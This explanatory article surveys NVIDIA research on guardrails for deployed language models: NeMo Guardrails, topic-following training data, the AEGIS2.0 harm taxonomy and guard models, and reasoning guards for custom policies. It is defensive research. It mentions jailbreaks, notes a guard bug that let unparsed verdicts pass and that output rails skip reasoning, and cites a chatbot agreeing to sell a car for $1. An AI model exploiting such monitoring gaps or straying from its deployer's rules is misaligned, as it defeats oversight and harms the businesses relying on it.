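# Makesh Narsimhan Sreedhar on safety for deployed language models: rails, taxonomies and guard models

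## What are guardrails outside the model, and how do programmable rails work?

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Most people use these models through applications, such as a bank's help desk or a carmaker's in-car assistant. Each application has its own limits. The bank's assistant should discuss accounts but not elections, and it should not make up an interest rate. A guardrail, or rail, is a constraint on what a language model application may accept, say or do. Developers need rails because, as Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues observed in *NeMo Guardrails* (2023), users can easily lead a model off topic, models produce false statements, and attackers can extract harmful answers with jailbreaks, which are messages written to trick a model past its restrictions.

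Makesh Narsimhan Sreedhar is the third of that paper's five authors. The chip company NVIDIA's author page, *Makesh Sreedhar*, describes him as an applied scientist who works on model alignment and guardrails. He also contributed to NVIDIA's October 2026 model report, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). His other safety papers are joint work too. *CantTalkAboutThis* is about keeping chatbots on topic. He is the first of four authors on its 2024 preprint, according to dblp's bibliography, *Makesh Narsimhan Sreedhar*. He is second on the conference version, after Traian Rebedea, according to the ACL Anthology's page, *Makesh Sreedhar*. Another bibliography, also titled *Makesh Narsimhan Sreedhar*, lists three more papers from 2025: *AEGIS2.0*, *Safety Through Reasoning* and *Pluralistic Behavior Suite*.

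### Embedded and programmable rails

Rebedea and colleagues base their paper on a distinction between embedded and programmable rails. An embedded rail is a constraint trained into the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. It usually comes from alignment training, in which developers fine-tune a model on examples or feedback so that it behaves as they intend. For example, an embedded rail can make a model decline to explain how to build a weapon, whichever application it runs in. A programmable rail sits outside the model. The application's developer writes it, and separate software applies it while the application runs.

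The case for putting guardrails outside the model is largely practical. According to Rebedea and colleagues, alignment training requires a large set of labelled responses for each rail, and users cannot easily change the result afterwards. A bank that wants its assistant to avoid politics would have to retrain the model or hire someone to do it, whereas with a programmable rail it can edit a file. A compliance officer can read the file to check the rule, which still applies if the bank switches to another company's model.

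Developers could already add a rule to a running application easily by writing it into the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the user's message. Rebedea and colleagues count prompting as the most common kind of user-defined rail. But an instruction in a prompt is only text, and the model may not follow it. Their toolkit, NeMo Guardrails, which NVIDIA released as open-source software, borrows the dialogue manager from older chatbots. This program keeps track of where a conversation stands and picks the next move. In those older systems, a designer listed in advance every intent a user could have and every reply the bot could give, which gave tight control but made conversations rigid and took a great deal of manual work. NeMo Guardrails keeps the dialogue manager but uses a language model in place of the closed lists.

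### From the user's message to the reply

The toolkit acts as a proxy between the user and the model, so every message in either direction passes through it. Developers write their rails in Colang, a small modelling language that mixes English with Python-like syntax. Its central concept is the canonical form, a short plain-language statement of what a message means. In an introductory post, NVIDIA gives the example of "Hi", "Hello!" and "Hey there!", which all reduce to *express greeting*. Rebedea and colleagues credit the mechanism to a 2022 paper by Sreedhar and Christopher Parisien. The developer supplies some canonical forms and the model can generate new ones in the same manner, whereas older chatbots relied on a fixed set of intents.

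A developer also writes flows, which are sequences of canonical forms and actions that specify how part of a conversation should go. For example, a bank's assistant might have a rule against discussing politics. The rule is an example from the paper, while the bank and the wording are illustrative. The developer defines a form, *ask about politics*, with a few sample messages, and a flow in which that form leads to the bot's step *inform cannot answer*. A customer then types, "Which party would be better for my mortgage?"

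The runtime, the part of the toolkit that executes the rails, first works out a canonical form for this message. It searches a vector database, which stores texts with similar meanings close together, for the sample messages nearest to the new one. Then it assembles a prompt for the model, which in the version that Rebedea and colleagues print has a general description of the assistant, a sample conversation, the five nearest examples with their canonical forms, and the current conversation. The model, with its randomness setting (the "temperature") at zero, completes the pattern by writing a form for the customer's message. If all goes well, the form is *ask about politics*.

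Next, the runtime determines what the bot should do. The form matches the developer's flow, so the dialogue manager takes the next step, *inform cannot answer*, from the flow without using the model. If no flow had matched, the model would have generated a next step by analogy with the flows it had seen. Rebedea and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant whose developer wrote a flow for bus tickets but none for flights. When a user wants to fly, the model should generate a similar sequence.

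Last, the model writes the reply at a higher temperature so that the wording can vary. The prompt now contains the step *inform cannot answer*, so the model politely refuses.

Once the politics flow starts, the assistant must follow it, but a language model decides whether it starts. Because the customer's question mentions a mortgage, the model could have labelled it *ask about mortgages*. The politics flow would then never have started, and the assistant might well have given its view of the parties.

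Rebedea and colleagues tested how often a model assigns the right canonical form to a user's message. They drew 231 messages from a public set of banking questions with 77 intents, taking at most three per intent, and turned each intent into a canonical form. With all the available sample messages in the database, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produced the right form for 77% of the messages. This fell to 65% with three stored samples per form and 50% with one. On a second set, of small talk, the figures were 89%, 82% and 65% respectively. They concluded that a developer should store at least three samples for each form.

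OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo did much worse on the banking questions, at 38%, mainly because it worded its canonical forms differently and so failed the exact match. Its score rose to 73% when forms with a close enough meaning were also accepted. The open model llama2-13b-chat reached 76% on exact matches, so a rail of this kind did not need the largest model. Telling apart 77 kinds of banking question is harder than spotting politics, so a developer with one broad prohibition could expect better results than these, but the error rates are still too high to treat a flow as a guarantee.

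### Checks on what goes in and what comes out

Rebedea and colleagues call flows that steer the conversation "topical rails". The toolkit also has execution rails, which are pieces of Python code that a flow can call to inspect a message or a reply. It includes ready-made execution rails for moderation, fact-checking and hallucination, each of which works by prompting a language model with a yes-or-no question.

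Moderation uses an input rail and an output rail. The input rail prompts a model to check whether the user's message would make a language model break moderation policies. If it would, the user gets a standard notice instead of a reply. The output rail prompts a model to check whether the finished reply is "legal, ethical and not harmful to any person". A reply reaches the user only if both checks pass.

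The fact-checking rail is for applications that search documents for relevant passages and have a model write an answer from them. The rail prompts a model to judge whether the passages support the answer. For the test, text-davinci-003 rewrote some correct answers from MS MARCO, a public collection of questions with source passages, into similar-looking ones that the passages did not support. Both OpenAI models distinguished the original answers from the altered ones with about 80% accuracy, which is useful for flagging doubtful answers, though about one verdict in five was wrong.

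When there is no document to check an answer against, the hallucination rail checks for consistency. The runtime has the model answer the same question several times at high temperature and checks whether one of the answers agrees with the rest, since invented details tend to differ between attempts. The evaluation used 20 questions with false premises, such as when the undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was established, and counted anything but a deflection as a failure. On its own, text-davinci-003 deflected none of them, and the rail intercepted 70%. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the share handled properly rose from 65% to 95%, or to 90% according to the 25% gain reported in the paper's appendix, a difference of one question. The rail will not catch a model that gives the same wrong answer every time, and these questions do not test for that.

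The developer decides what happens after a failed check. The paper's sample flows replace an unsupported answer about a report with a message that the answer is unknown, but leave a suspected hallucination on the screen and add a warning beneath it.

### The moderation test, and how to score a filter

Rebedea and colleagues tested the moderation rails most fully, using 200 prompts from two datasets published by the AI company Anthropic. Half were harmful, drawn from those that human annotators had rated most successful at getting bad answers out of a model, and half were ordinary requests for help. The two models tested are now several generations old, so the results are dated, but they show what a rail can add.

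| Set-up | Harmful prompts blocked | Helpful prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 alone | 24% | 0% |
| text-davinci-003 with input rail | 87% | 3% |
| text-davinci-003 with both rails | 97% | 5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo alone | 93% | 0% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo with both rails | about 99% | 2% |

The rails made a large difference with text-davinci-003. The model answered three in four harmful requests when given them directly, but caught most of them when asked whether a model should answer. The rails could add little to gpt-3.5-turbo, which had stronger embedded rails. They blocked six more harmful prompts in a hundred, but also blocked two helpful ones.

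Any filter of this kind can go wrong in two ways, and researchers use a standard set of scores to keep them apart. Precision is the share of blocked prompts that deserved blocking. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the filter blocked. The paper reports only the percentages in the table; the scores that follow are arithmetic on them. With both rails, text-davinci-003 blocked 97 harmful prompts and 5 helpful ones, 102 in all. Its precision was therefore 97/102, or about 0.95, and its recall 97/100, or 0.97. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean:

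F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 here is about 0.96. F1 ranges from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Because it is a harmonic mean, it is high only when precision and recall are both high. A filter that blocked all 200 prompts would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.5, giving an F1 of 0.67.

Precision depends heavily on the mix of prompts, and a bank's help desk would receive a much smaller share of harmful messages than a test set that is half harmful. If one message in a hundred were harmful and the rails erred at the same rates as before, then out of 10,000 messages they would block 97 of the 100 harmful ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Recall would still be 0.97, but precision would drop to 0.16, so about five in every six blocked messages would be harmless. For a deployed application, the 5% of harmless messages blocked, shown in the right-hand column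 of the table, may therefore matter more than the 97% of harmful ones beside it.

Rebedea and colleagues note that the output rail is also hard to score because organisations disagree about which replies are acceptable, so there is no single right answer. They therefore let each organisation reword the question that the rail sends to the model.

### The price, and how the toolkit runs rails now

In the 2023 design, each user message triggers three calls to the model, to generate the canonical form, the next step and the reply. The calls must run in sequence because each needs the result of the one before. Rebedea and colleagues estimated that this takes about three times as long and costs about three times as much as a normal call, and they were looking into merging the three calls into one. They also planned to supplement the prompts behind some execution rails with models customised for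 the task.

NVIDIA released a set of ready-packaged guard models in January 2025, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Nvidia releases microservices to safeguard AI agents* (2025). Guard models are separate, usually small models that judge whether a prompt or a response breaks a policy. NVIDIA described three: one for content safety, trained on the company's human-annotated Aegis data, one for topic control and one for jailbreak detection. A small model answers faster and needs less hardware than the large one that writes the replies, and NVIDIA gave lower latency as a main reason for using small models.

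Running checks in parallel also saved time. NVIDIA added parallel input and output rails in version 0.15.0 of the toolkit, according to its *Release Notes* for that version, so the user waits only for the slowest check instead of for each one in turn. In 2026, NVIDIA added a second engine, IORails, which its *Release Notes* for version 0.21.0 describe as an optional fast path for content-safety, topic and jailbreak checks. The older engine, LLMRails, still handles everything else.

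According to NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support*, the toolkit's recommended entry point now chooses between the two by reading the developer's configuration. IORails handles input rails, output rails and checks on tool calls, which are a model's requests to operate other software. It calls each check directly, without using Colang's dialogue machinery. It can run 59 of the 78 ready-made checks that a developer can switch on by name. It can also have the model start its reply while the input checks are still running, then discard the reply if a check fails. This saves time on harmless messages but wastes some computation on those that fail.

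Only LLMRails still supports the dialogue flows of the 2023 paper. In NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview*, they are one of five stages a message can pass through, in this order: input rails, retrieval rails (for fetched documents), dialog rails, execution rails and output rails. Whether the runtime generates a canonical form depends on the configuration. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists input and output rails as the most common. The toolkit began as a way to script conversations around a model, but much of its use now seems to be filtering inputs and outputs.

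NVIDIA advertises that five guardrails running in parallel on its graphics processors add about half a second. It also claims that they raise compliance with policy, giving the factor as 1.4 in one sentence and 1.5 in another. The half-second figure is more informative, though it comes from the vendor. It is also hard to compare with the threefold delay from 2023, which was a ratio and included dialogue steps that the fast engine leaves out.

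Rails can have bugs like any other software. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, before version 0.24.0 IORails could treat a content-safety verdict it failed to parse as a pass. Since that release, it reports the error, and it blocks the text if an output check hits an error in the middle of a streamed reply. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but on both engines the output rails check only the final answer, by design.

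## How are limits on topics and harmful content turned into training data?

Topical rails and moderation rails both rely on a language model to judge, for example, whether a message concerns politics or asks for something harmful. The quality of that judgement depends largely on the model's training examples. Sreedhar co-authored two papers that provide such examples, one for topics and one for harmful content.

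### Topic rules in plain language

Developers using NeMo Guardrails write topic rules in a special language, Colang. In *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) instead had developers write the rules in ordinary language in the system prompt, the instruction an application gives a model before the conversation begins. The researchers considered this more accessible and intuitive. It also suits rules that are hard to express as a flow. In one of their examples, an assistant that books eye exams should keep a supportive tone, ask about symptoms if the user is unsure which exam to have, and avoid giving medical opinions.

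A model may not comply with a rule set in its prompt. Sreedhar and colleagues mention a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a car for $1. They found that existing training data concentrated on tasks such as mathematics and reasoning, and did little to teach models to stay on topic. They therefore built a dataset for what they call topic-following, which means keeping to the subjects and procedure set in the instructions and declining the rest. This approach combines programmable and embedded rails, because developers still write the rules outside the model, but training adjusts its weights to help it follow such rules.

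### Building the dialogues

Language models wrote nearly all of the data. OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo first produced 60 scenarios, such as closing a bank account, in each of nine domains: health, banking, insurance, travel, taxes, legal matters, education, computer troubleshooting and real estate. It generated ten at a time, with the earlier ones included in its prompt to avoid repeats. The team then compared the scenarios in pairs and flagged fewer than 2% of the pairs as similar in wording or meaning.

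For each of 540 scenarios, the model wrote a detailed system instruction that covered awkward cases, such as a user who has forgotten their identification. The team then generated two complete dialogues per scenario that followed the instruction, each about 20 turns long, for a total of 1,080. They generated each dialogue in a single call, after finding that the dialogues were no better when two copies of a model played the user and the assistant.

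The last step added distractors, user messages meant to draw the assistant away from its task. For each dialogue, a model generated five distractors and a position for each. In the training data, the assistant answers every distractor with the same sentence: "I am sorry! I can only answer questions related to the scenario." The ordinary turns remain in the dialogue, so a model trained on it learns both when to help and when to decline.

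Some distractors are much harder to spot than others. Suppose an assistant that only books flights has just confirmed one to Miami. If the user then asks, "Can you recommend a good book to read?", the question plainly has nothing to do with flights. "What are some of the best beaches near Miami?" is subtler because it follows naturally from the booking. A human travel agent would probably answer it, but it is still outside the assistant's task.

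The team used Mixtral, an open model, to make a second version of the dialogues and distractors intended for commercial use, because OpenAI's terms restrict models trained on GPT-4's output to research. Mixtral's distractors were often on topic, so the team filtered them with a model trained on GPT-4's distractors. The second version still depended partly on GPT-4-turbo, which had written the scenarios and instructions.

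### Distractors written by people

Sreedhar and colleagues fine-tuned an NVIDIA model with 43 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion on this data. They used the banking dialogues only for testing. They also had two experts in dialogue systems write five distractors each for 20 of the banking dialogues, to test the models on less artificial distractors.

The table gives F1 scores for detecting distractors. F1 is more useful than accuracy here because only about 11% of the turns are distractors, so a model that never declined anything would still be right on about 89% of turns.

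| Model | Distractors written by GPT-4 | Distractors written by people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.815 | 0.675 |
| 43B, before topic training | 0.337 | 0.179 |
| 43B, trained on GPT-4 data | 0.993 | 0.840 |
| 43B, trained on Mixtral data | 0.938 | 0.870 |
| Llama 3 8B, before topic training | not reported | 0.278 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on Mixtral data | not reported | 0.885 |

After topic training, the 8B model caught about four in five of the human-written distractors, whereas GPT-4-turbo, a much stronger model in general, caught about half. The 43B model scored 0.993 on synthetic distractors but only 0.840 on the human-written ones.

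The main reason seems to be that people wrote subtler distractors. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, classified two-thirds of the synthetic distractors as straying from the permitted subject, against one-third of the human ones. The rest of the human set was spread more evenly over breaches of the prescribed procedure, forbidden subjects and tone. The human distractors were also closer in meaning to the assistant's preceding message. In the scenario about closing a bank account, for example, the synthetic distractor is a question about trends in digital payments, while the human one is about how many transactions are pending, which someone closing an account could well need to know. Some of the models' "errors" may therefore be reasonable disagreements about where the topic ends, and Sreedhar and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary can be highly subjective.

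The scoring probably favoured the tuned models. A program looked for phrases such as "I am sorry" and "related to the scenario", which those models had learned to use. The other models were only told to give a set refusal, which the paper prints in two versions. The version in the appendix, "This question is not relevant to the scenario", contains none of the phrases the paper lists. If the program did not also look for that wording, it would have counted some proper refusals as failures. A model that tactfully steered the user back to the task could also have scored lower.

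The test is also small, with about 100 human-written distractors, all about banking. The 8B model's lead over the 43B model could easily be chance. Its lead over GPT-4-turbo is much larger, but how well it would hold in other domains is unknown.

Two further experiments suggest why untuned models have trouble staying on topic. When the team prompted GPT-4-turbo to reason step by step about whether the user's last message fitted the scenario, its F1 on the human distractors rose to 0.727. This resembles the 2023 moderation test, in which text-davinci-003 recognised many harmful requests it would otherwise have answered. The untuned 43B model also engaged with more distractors as the conversation went on, from 22% at the first turn to 86% at the ninth. After topic training, it engaged with none at the first turn and 2% at the ninth.

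### A taxonomy of harms

Topic limits differ between applications, but most developers want to block threats and assistance with crimes. A guard model can learn these common prohibitions from a large set of examples labelled using a risk taxonomy, which is a defined list of harm categories. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) published both a taxonomy and a labelled dataset in *AEGIS2.0*. Sreedhar is the third of the paper's seven authors and one of three listed as primary and equal contributors.

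| Level | Categories |
|---|---|
| Core (12) | hate; sexual content; sexual content involving minors; suicide and self-harm; violence; threats; harassment; profanity; guns and illegal weapons; controlled substances; criminal planning or confessions; personal information and privacy |
| Fine-grained (9) | illegal activity; immoral or unethical content; unauthorised advice; politics, misinformation and conspiracy; fraud and deception; copyright and plagiarism; high-risk government decisions; malware; manipulation |

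The core categories come mostly from existing lists, including those of OpenAI and Meta, with some changes. For instance, the team put confessions under criminal planning because a user might tell a chatbot about a crime, and flagging the confession could help prevent a worse crime.

The fine-grained categories came from the labelling. Annotators marked harmful content that fitted no core category as "Other", then either picked from a list of candidate hazards or described the problem in their own words. The team later sorted these answers into the nine categories. This let the taxonomy grow without anyone having to foresee every harm, but the categories have few examples and some, such as "immoral or unethical", are vague.

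Annotators could also choose "Needs Caution" when they lacked the context to decide. A developer can treat such cases as safe or unsafe. For example, a games company might tolerate dark humour that a business application would block. "Needs Caution" was the majority label for 3,840 of the 29,048 human-annotated samples, and counting those as unsafe would raise the unsafe share from 52% to 65%. Ghosh and colleagues counted them as safe in all their experiments, so their results apply only to the permissive version of the guard.

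### Labels from people and from a jury of models

The full dataset has 34,248 samples, of which 16,880 are prompts alone and 17,368 are prompts with a response. The prompts come from public collections, including one of jailbreaks. Mistral-7B, an early open model that complied with many harmful requests, wrote most of the responses. This gave the dataset many harmful answers but few refusals, so the team had a newer model, Google's Gemma-2-27B, write 5,200 responses that declined or redirected a harmful request.

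Licensing partly determined the choice of models. WildGuardMix, a dataset of about 92,000 samples for training the guard model WildGuard, was an obvious alternative, but GPT-4 had generated 85% of its training portion, which constrains commercial use. BeaverTails and ToxicChat, two other public datasets, had similar problems, and Meta had not released the data behind its Llama Guard models. Ghosh and colleagues used only prompts and models whose licences allow commercial use, so that a company could train a guard model on the data and use that model in a product. According to Mindgard's *AI safety datasets*, the released version of their dataset has 33,416 samples under the CC-BY-4.0 licence, which permits commercial use with attribution.

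Twelve annotators living in the United States did the human labelling over about six months. They produced 86,736 annotations, roughly three per sample. They agreed about 74% of the time, so even after training they often disagreed about what was harmful or which category applied. A majority vote determined whether a sample was labelled safe or unsafe.

To save effort, the annotators labelled each conversation as a whole, but that label can be wrong for the model's response. If a user asks how to make a bomb and the model refuses, the conversation is unsafe because of the question, but the refusal is harmless. A guard model trained on the conversation's label would learn to block refusals.

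The team used a jury of three language models: Mixtral-8x22B, Mistral-NeMo and Gemma-2-27B. When the human vote on a conversation was "unsafe", each model judged the response separately and the majority decided its label. When the human vote was "safe", the response kept that label. The team had compared four candidate models and chosen the combination that agreed best with WildGuard on 2,000 samples. They could not use WildGuard's labels in the released data because of its licence, but in an experiment with those labels the guard averaged an F1 of 0.824, slightly better than with the jury's labels.

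### How the guard model performed

Ghosh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on this data to produce a guard model. The model takes the conversation and the list of categories, and returns separate verdicts on the prompt and the response, with the names of any categories violated. The names matter because an application usually has to tell the user why it blocked a request.

The main comparison averages four F1 scores from public datasets, two for judging prompts and two for judging responses. WildGuard averaged 0.828, the Aegis guard 0.808, and Meta's LlamaGuard3-8B, which started from the same base model as the Aegis guard, 0.764. The last figure appears to be a mistake, since the four LlamaGuard3-8B scores in the paper average 0.790, which would reduce the Aegis guard's lead over it from 0.044 to 0.018.

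WildGuard had an advantage because three of the four scores come from datasets close to its own training data. On the fourth, OpenAI's moderation set, the Aegis guard led by 0.770 to 0.721. It also led on the Aegis test set, where it had the same kind of advantage. The two models seem about equally good, and the Aegis guard needed much less training data. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, guard models still have no common evaluation standard, so these rankings depend heavily on the choice of tests.

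The team also removed parts of the training set-up one after another to see what each contributed:

| Training set-up | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Full Aegis guard | 0.808 |
| Without the synthetic refusals | 0.803 |
| Also without the fine-grained categories | 0.787 |
| Also without the jury's labels | 0.653 |

The jury's labels mattered most. Without them, the guard's scores for judging responses fell from 0.753 to 0.511 on one dataset and from 0.789 to 0.521 on the other, as one would expect if it had learned to treat refusals as harmful.

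The evidence for the fine-grained categories is weaker. They raised the average from 0.787 to 0.803 when the training data had no synthetic refusals. But once the team added the refusals, a guard with only the core categories scored 0.813, slightly above the full guard's 0.808. The extra categories can help explain a verdict, but they do not clearly make it more accurate.

### Topic-following as a general form of moderation

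A topic-following model has to decide at each turn whether its instructions allow it to engage with the user. A guard model that judges prompts makes much the same decision, except that its instructions are about harm. If both decisions rely on the same skill, training on harmless distractors about banks and eye exams should help a model enforce safety rules.

Sreedhar and colleagues had already found some support for this. They gave the original Llama Guard's safety policy to their tuned 43B model, which had no specific training in moderation. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, the model scored an F1 of 0.54 against Llama Guard's 0.55. It caught more of the toxic messages, but over half the messages it flagged were harmless. On SimpleSafetyTests, which has 100 prompts about severe harms, it scored 97%, ahead of GPT-4's 89%. Before topic training, the same model had scored 0.47 and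 93% on these two tests, so it already had much of this ability.

Ghosh and colleagues then trained a guard on the Aegis data and the topic dialogues together. Its average on the four standard scores was 0.816, hardly different from 0.808. They were more interested in whether it could apply rules it had not seen in training. They wrote policies for four new categories, each listing what is and is not allowed, and put them in the guard's prompt. The medical policy, for example, allows general information about treatments but forbids a personal diagnosis.

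| New category | F1, Aegis data only | F1, with topic data |
|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 0.722 | 0.748 |
| Legal advice | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Medical advice | 0.895 | 0.941 |
| Prompts for sexual or violent images | 0.699 | 0.772 |

All four scores improved, which fits the idea that topic data teaches a model to apply whatever rules it receives. But the test examples for these categories were synthetic, and the three kinds of advice were not entirely new because the taxonomy already includes "unauthorised advice". Some of the gain may also come from a difference in training, since the guard with topic data seems to have trained on full descriptions of the categories, while the standard guard saw only their names.

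Topic data gave mixed results in further tests on image prompts. It raised F1 from 0.318 to 0.613 on a public set of prompts that tend to produce nudity, but lowered it from 0.902 to 0.844 on an internal NVIDIA set. A developer adding a new rule would still need to test it.

### Gaps in the data, and other languages

Ghosh and colleagues list several weaknesses in their data. All the responses except the synthetic refusals come from one model, Mistral-7B, and newer models may phrase harmful answers differently. The annotators' backgrounds and the jury models' own training could bias the labels. Some serious categories, notably threats and sexual content involving minors, have too few examples. The data is mostly in English.

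Another NVIDIA team addressed the last problem in *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025), which expanded the Aegis data to 386,661 samples in nine languages and kept the same taxonomy. Ghosh is a co-author, but Sreedhar is not. The process needs no human annotators. A language model first separates samples tied to a particular culture from general ones, such as a question about how to rob a house. Another model adapts the cultural samples to the target region by changing details such as names, places and festivals, and Google Translate translates the results.

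A translation can change whether a sentence is harmful, so the team translated each sample back into English and ran the earlier English guard on both English versions. They kept the sample only if the two verdicts matched. This check needs few resources and no model that understands Thai or Hindi, but any mistakes the English guard makes can pass into the new data.

The new guard averaged an F1 of 0.842 over several multilingual tests, against 0.642 for the English one. Translation alone brought the score to 0.817. Adapting the samples to each culture added about 0.01, and extra jailbreak examples and filtering added the rest. The adaptation was sometimes superficial, and the rewriting model occasionally returned a text unchanged. Joshi and colleagues also note that a fixed taxonomy may miss harms specific to one culture. Annotators of the English data reported such harms under "Other",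 but the eight added languages had no annotators who could do so.

However, a developer can add categories by hand to the list in the prompt, including hazards that were not in the training data, according to NVIDIA's model card for this guard, *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025).

NVIDIA's June 2026 model still uses the original guard's taxonomy by default, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* (2026). It also checks images and can apply a developer's own policy. On the Aegis test set, NVIDIA reports F1 scores of 0.87 for prompts and 0.83 for responses. The 2025 guard scored 0.87 on both, so the new model is no better at the original English task, but it has half as many parameters and covers nine languages.

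## Can one guard model enforce each customer's own policy?

A guard model with a fixed list of harms works poorly for some applications. A bank may need a rule against its assistant giving investment advice, which most lists of harms would not include. A games studio may need an exception that lets its characters insult each other, which a standard guard would probably flag as harassment.

Both need a custom policy, a set of safety rules that the deployer writes and gives to the guard model at the time of use. Many guards cannot take one as input. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* presents a guard that can. According to OpenAI, a traditional classifier infers the rules from labelled examples without being given the policy, so its developers have to retrain it when the rules change.

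In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) compared guards that can take a policy in the prompt with guards that can't. WildGuard, whose prompt has no place for a policy, averaged an F1 of 0.832 on standard safety tests but only 0.688 on custom policies. Aegis, which receives its list of categories in the prompt, scored 0.837 on the standard tests and 0.832 on custom policies. The researchers then asked whether a guard would apply an unfamiliar policy better still if it wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Other teams had already built reasoning guards, notably GuardReasoner, so they focused on controlled comparisons of how to train and run them.

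### Training a guard to write its reasoning

Existing safety datasets contain verdicts but no explanations, so Sreedhar and colleagues had a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, write the explanations. For each example, they gave it the list of harms, the conversation and the correct verdicts, and told it to reason about why the verdicts were right. A guard model learns to write this kind of explanation, called a reasoning trace, before its verdict. For instance, if a user asks how to shoplift and the assistant refuses, DeepSeek-R1 might write that the request seeks help with a crime and that the refusal is harmless.

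The team read 100 of the first traces and found that DeepSeek-R1 often repeated itself, went on too long or mentioned the verdicts it had been given, which a guard in use won't have. The team wrote automatic filters for these faults, added a language model as a second judge, and regenerated traces until the quality improved. The filters checked the traces' form more than their reasoning, and the paper lists the lack of a thorough check on correctness among its limitations. If a label was wrong, DeepSeek-R1 would have had to argue for the wrong verdict.

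The team then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to write a trace followed by a verdict. They trained separate guards on WildGuardMix and on the Aegis data. For comparison, they trained the same base model on WildGuardMix with verdicts alone.

### Two tests of custom policies

The first test, DynaGuardrail, has four policies: general safety, no financial advice, no tax advice, and protection against prompt injection, in which a message carries instructions meant to hijack the model. The second test, CoSA, has five settings: a game developer, a public prosecutor, a book publisher, a film producer and an Arabic-language learning service. CoSA is harder in one respect, because a policy can allow content labelled harmful in the guard's training data, such as slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in a legal case.

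The table gives average F1 scores for guards trained on WildGuardMix, with the untrained base model for comparison.

| Training | Standard tests | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no guard training | 0.774 | 0.788 |
| Verdicts only | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Full reasoning | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| Full reasoning, 5,000 examples | 0.842 | 0.871 |
| Full reasoning, 500 examples | 0.828 | 0.864 |
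| One-sentence reasoning | 0.841 | 0.854 |
| Dual mode, reasoning off | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Dual mode, reasoning on | 0.846 | 0.868 |

Reasoning raised the score on the nine standard tests by only 0.009, mainly through gains on OpenAI's moderation set and XSTest, which checks for exaggerated caution. On the Aegis responses, the reasoning guard did worse, scoring 0.770 compared with 0.812 without reasoning.

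The gain on custom policies was larger, and nearly all of it came from CoSA, where F1 rose from 0.818 to 0.882. On DynaGuardrail, F1 rose only from 0.871 to 0.876, which Sreedhar and colleagues attribute to overlap between those policies and the harms in the training data. Even this small gain is doubtful, because the four category scores in the paper's appendix average about 0.88 for the verdict-only guard, which would put it slightly above the 0.876.

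Reasoning looks worthwhile for the games studio, since the score for game development rose from 0.720 to 0.865. The bank's gain was smaller, from 0.836 to 0.855 on the rule against financial advice. This pattern makes sense if the main difficulty is unlearning. A guard trained on thousands of insults labelled harmful can easily flag the next one regardless of the policy, and having it write out which rule applies may make this less likely.

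The CoSA scores are also less stable than the others. When the team ran the same reasoning guard four times, its CoSA average had a standard deviation of 0.02, so small differences on that test mean little.

### How much data and how much reasoning

A reasoning guard trained on 5,000 random examples matched one trained on the full set on standard tests and came close on custom policies. Even one trained on 500 examples for 50 passes beat the verdict-only guard on custom policies. But with the usual number of passes, guards trained on 500 examples averaged only 0.746 on the standard tests.

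Sreedhar and colleagues conclude that reasoning guards need less training data than verdict-only guards. But they report no results for verdict-only guards trained on the smaller subsets, so the performance of those guards might also have levelled off at about 5,000 examples.

Adding the topic-following dialogues helped about as much as reasoning did. Ghosh and colleagues had found that these dialogues helped the Aegis guard with new categories. In this study, the dialogues raised the 5,000-example guard's average custom-policy score from 0.871 to 0.893. Again the gain came from CoSA, which rose from 0.862 to 0.909, while DynaGuardrail hardly changed. For the guard trained on Aegis data, the dialogues raised the average from 0.861 to 0.872. The team did not report results for a verdict-only guard trained with the dialogues, so it is unclear how much adding reasoning would improve such a guard.

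The original traces averaged 15 sentences, or about 300 tokens (word fragments). DeepSeek-R1 also condensed them to various lengths, down to a single sentence of about 15 tokens. With one-sentence traces, the guard did as well on standard tests as it did with full traces, but it lost much of the advantage on custom policies, scoring 0.854. Adding the topic dialogues raised that score to 0.876, about the same as full traces without the dialogues.

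That matters because reasoning takes time. The verdict-only guard averaged 0.019 seconds per example. Full reasoning raised that by 170.7%, to about 0.051 seconds, and one-sentence reasoning raised it by 34.9%, to about 0.026 seconds. These averages come from eight data-centre GPUs processing examples in batches, so a single user would probably wait longer.

The team also tried to improve the guard with difficult examples. They had a trained guard judge each WildGuardMix example four times and picked those it got right only two or three times. A second round of fine-tuning with extra copies of these examples raised the standard score to 0.848.

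Reinforcement learning on the difficult examples failed. The team used GRPO, a method in which the model answers each example several times and training reinforces the answers that score better than the rest. The reward depended on whether the verdict was correct. In the best run, F1 rose by 1% on one test of responses but fell by 1–2% on all the other standard tests, and the average fell by 1.1%. The reinforcement-trained guards tended to miss harmful content, even when the team weighted missed harms and false alarms differently.

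### When to switch reasoning on

A dual-mode guard can answer with or without reasoning. To train one, Sreedhar and colleagues randomly split the examples in half. One half had reasoning traces and the other had only verdicts, and a marker at the start of each prompt indicated which kind of answer to give. A developer can then choose the mode by changing the marker.

With reasoning off, the dual-mode guard scored 0.847 on standard tests, compared with 0.832 for the guard trained without reasoning traces. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on traces, even when the guard doesn't generate any. On custom policies, turning reasoning on raised the score from 0.855 to 0.868. The paper recommends leaving reasoning off when the policy matches the one used in training, and turning it on when the policy is new or altered.

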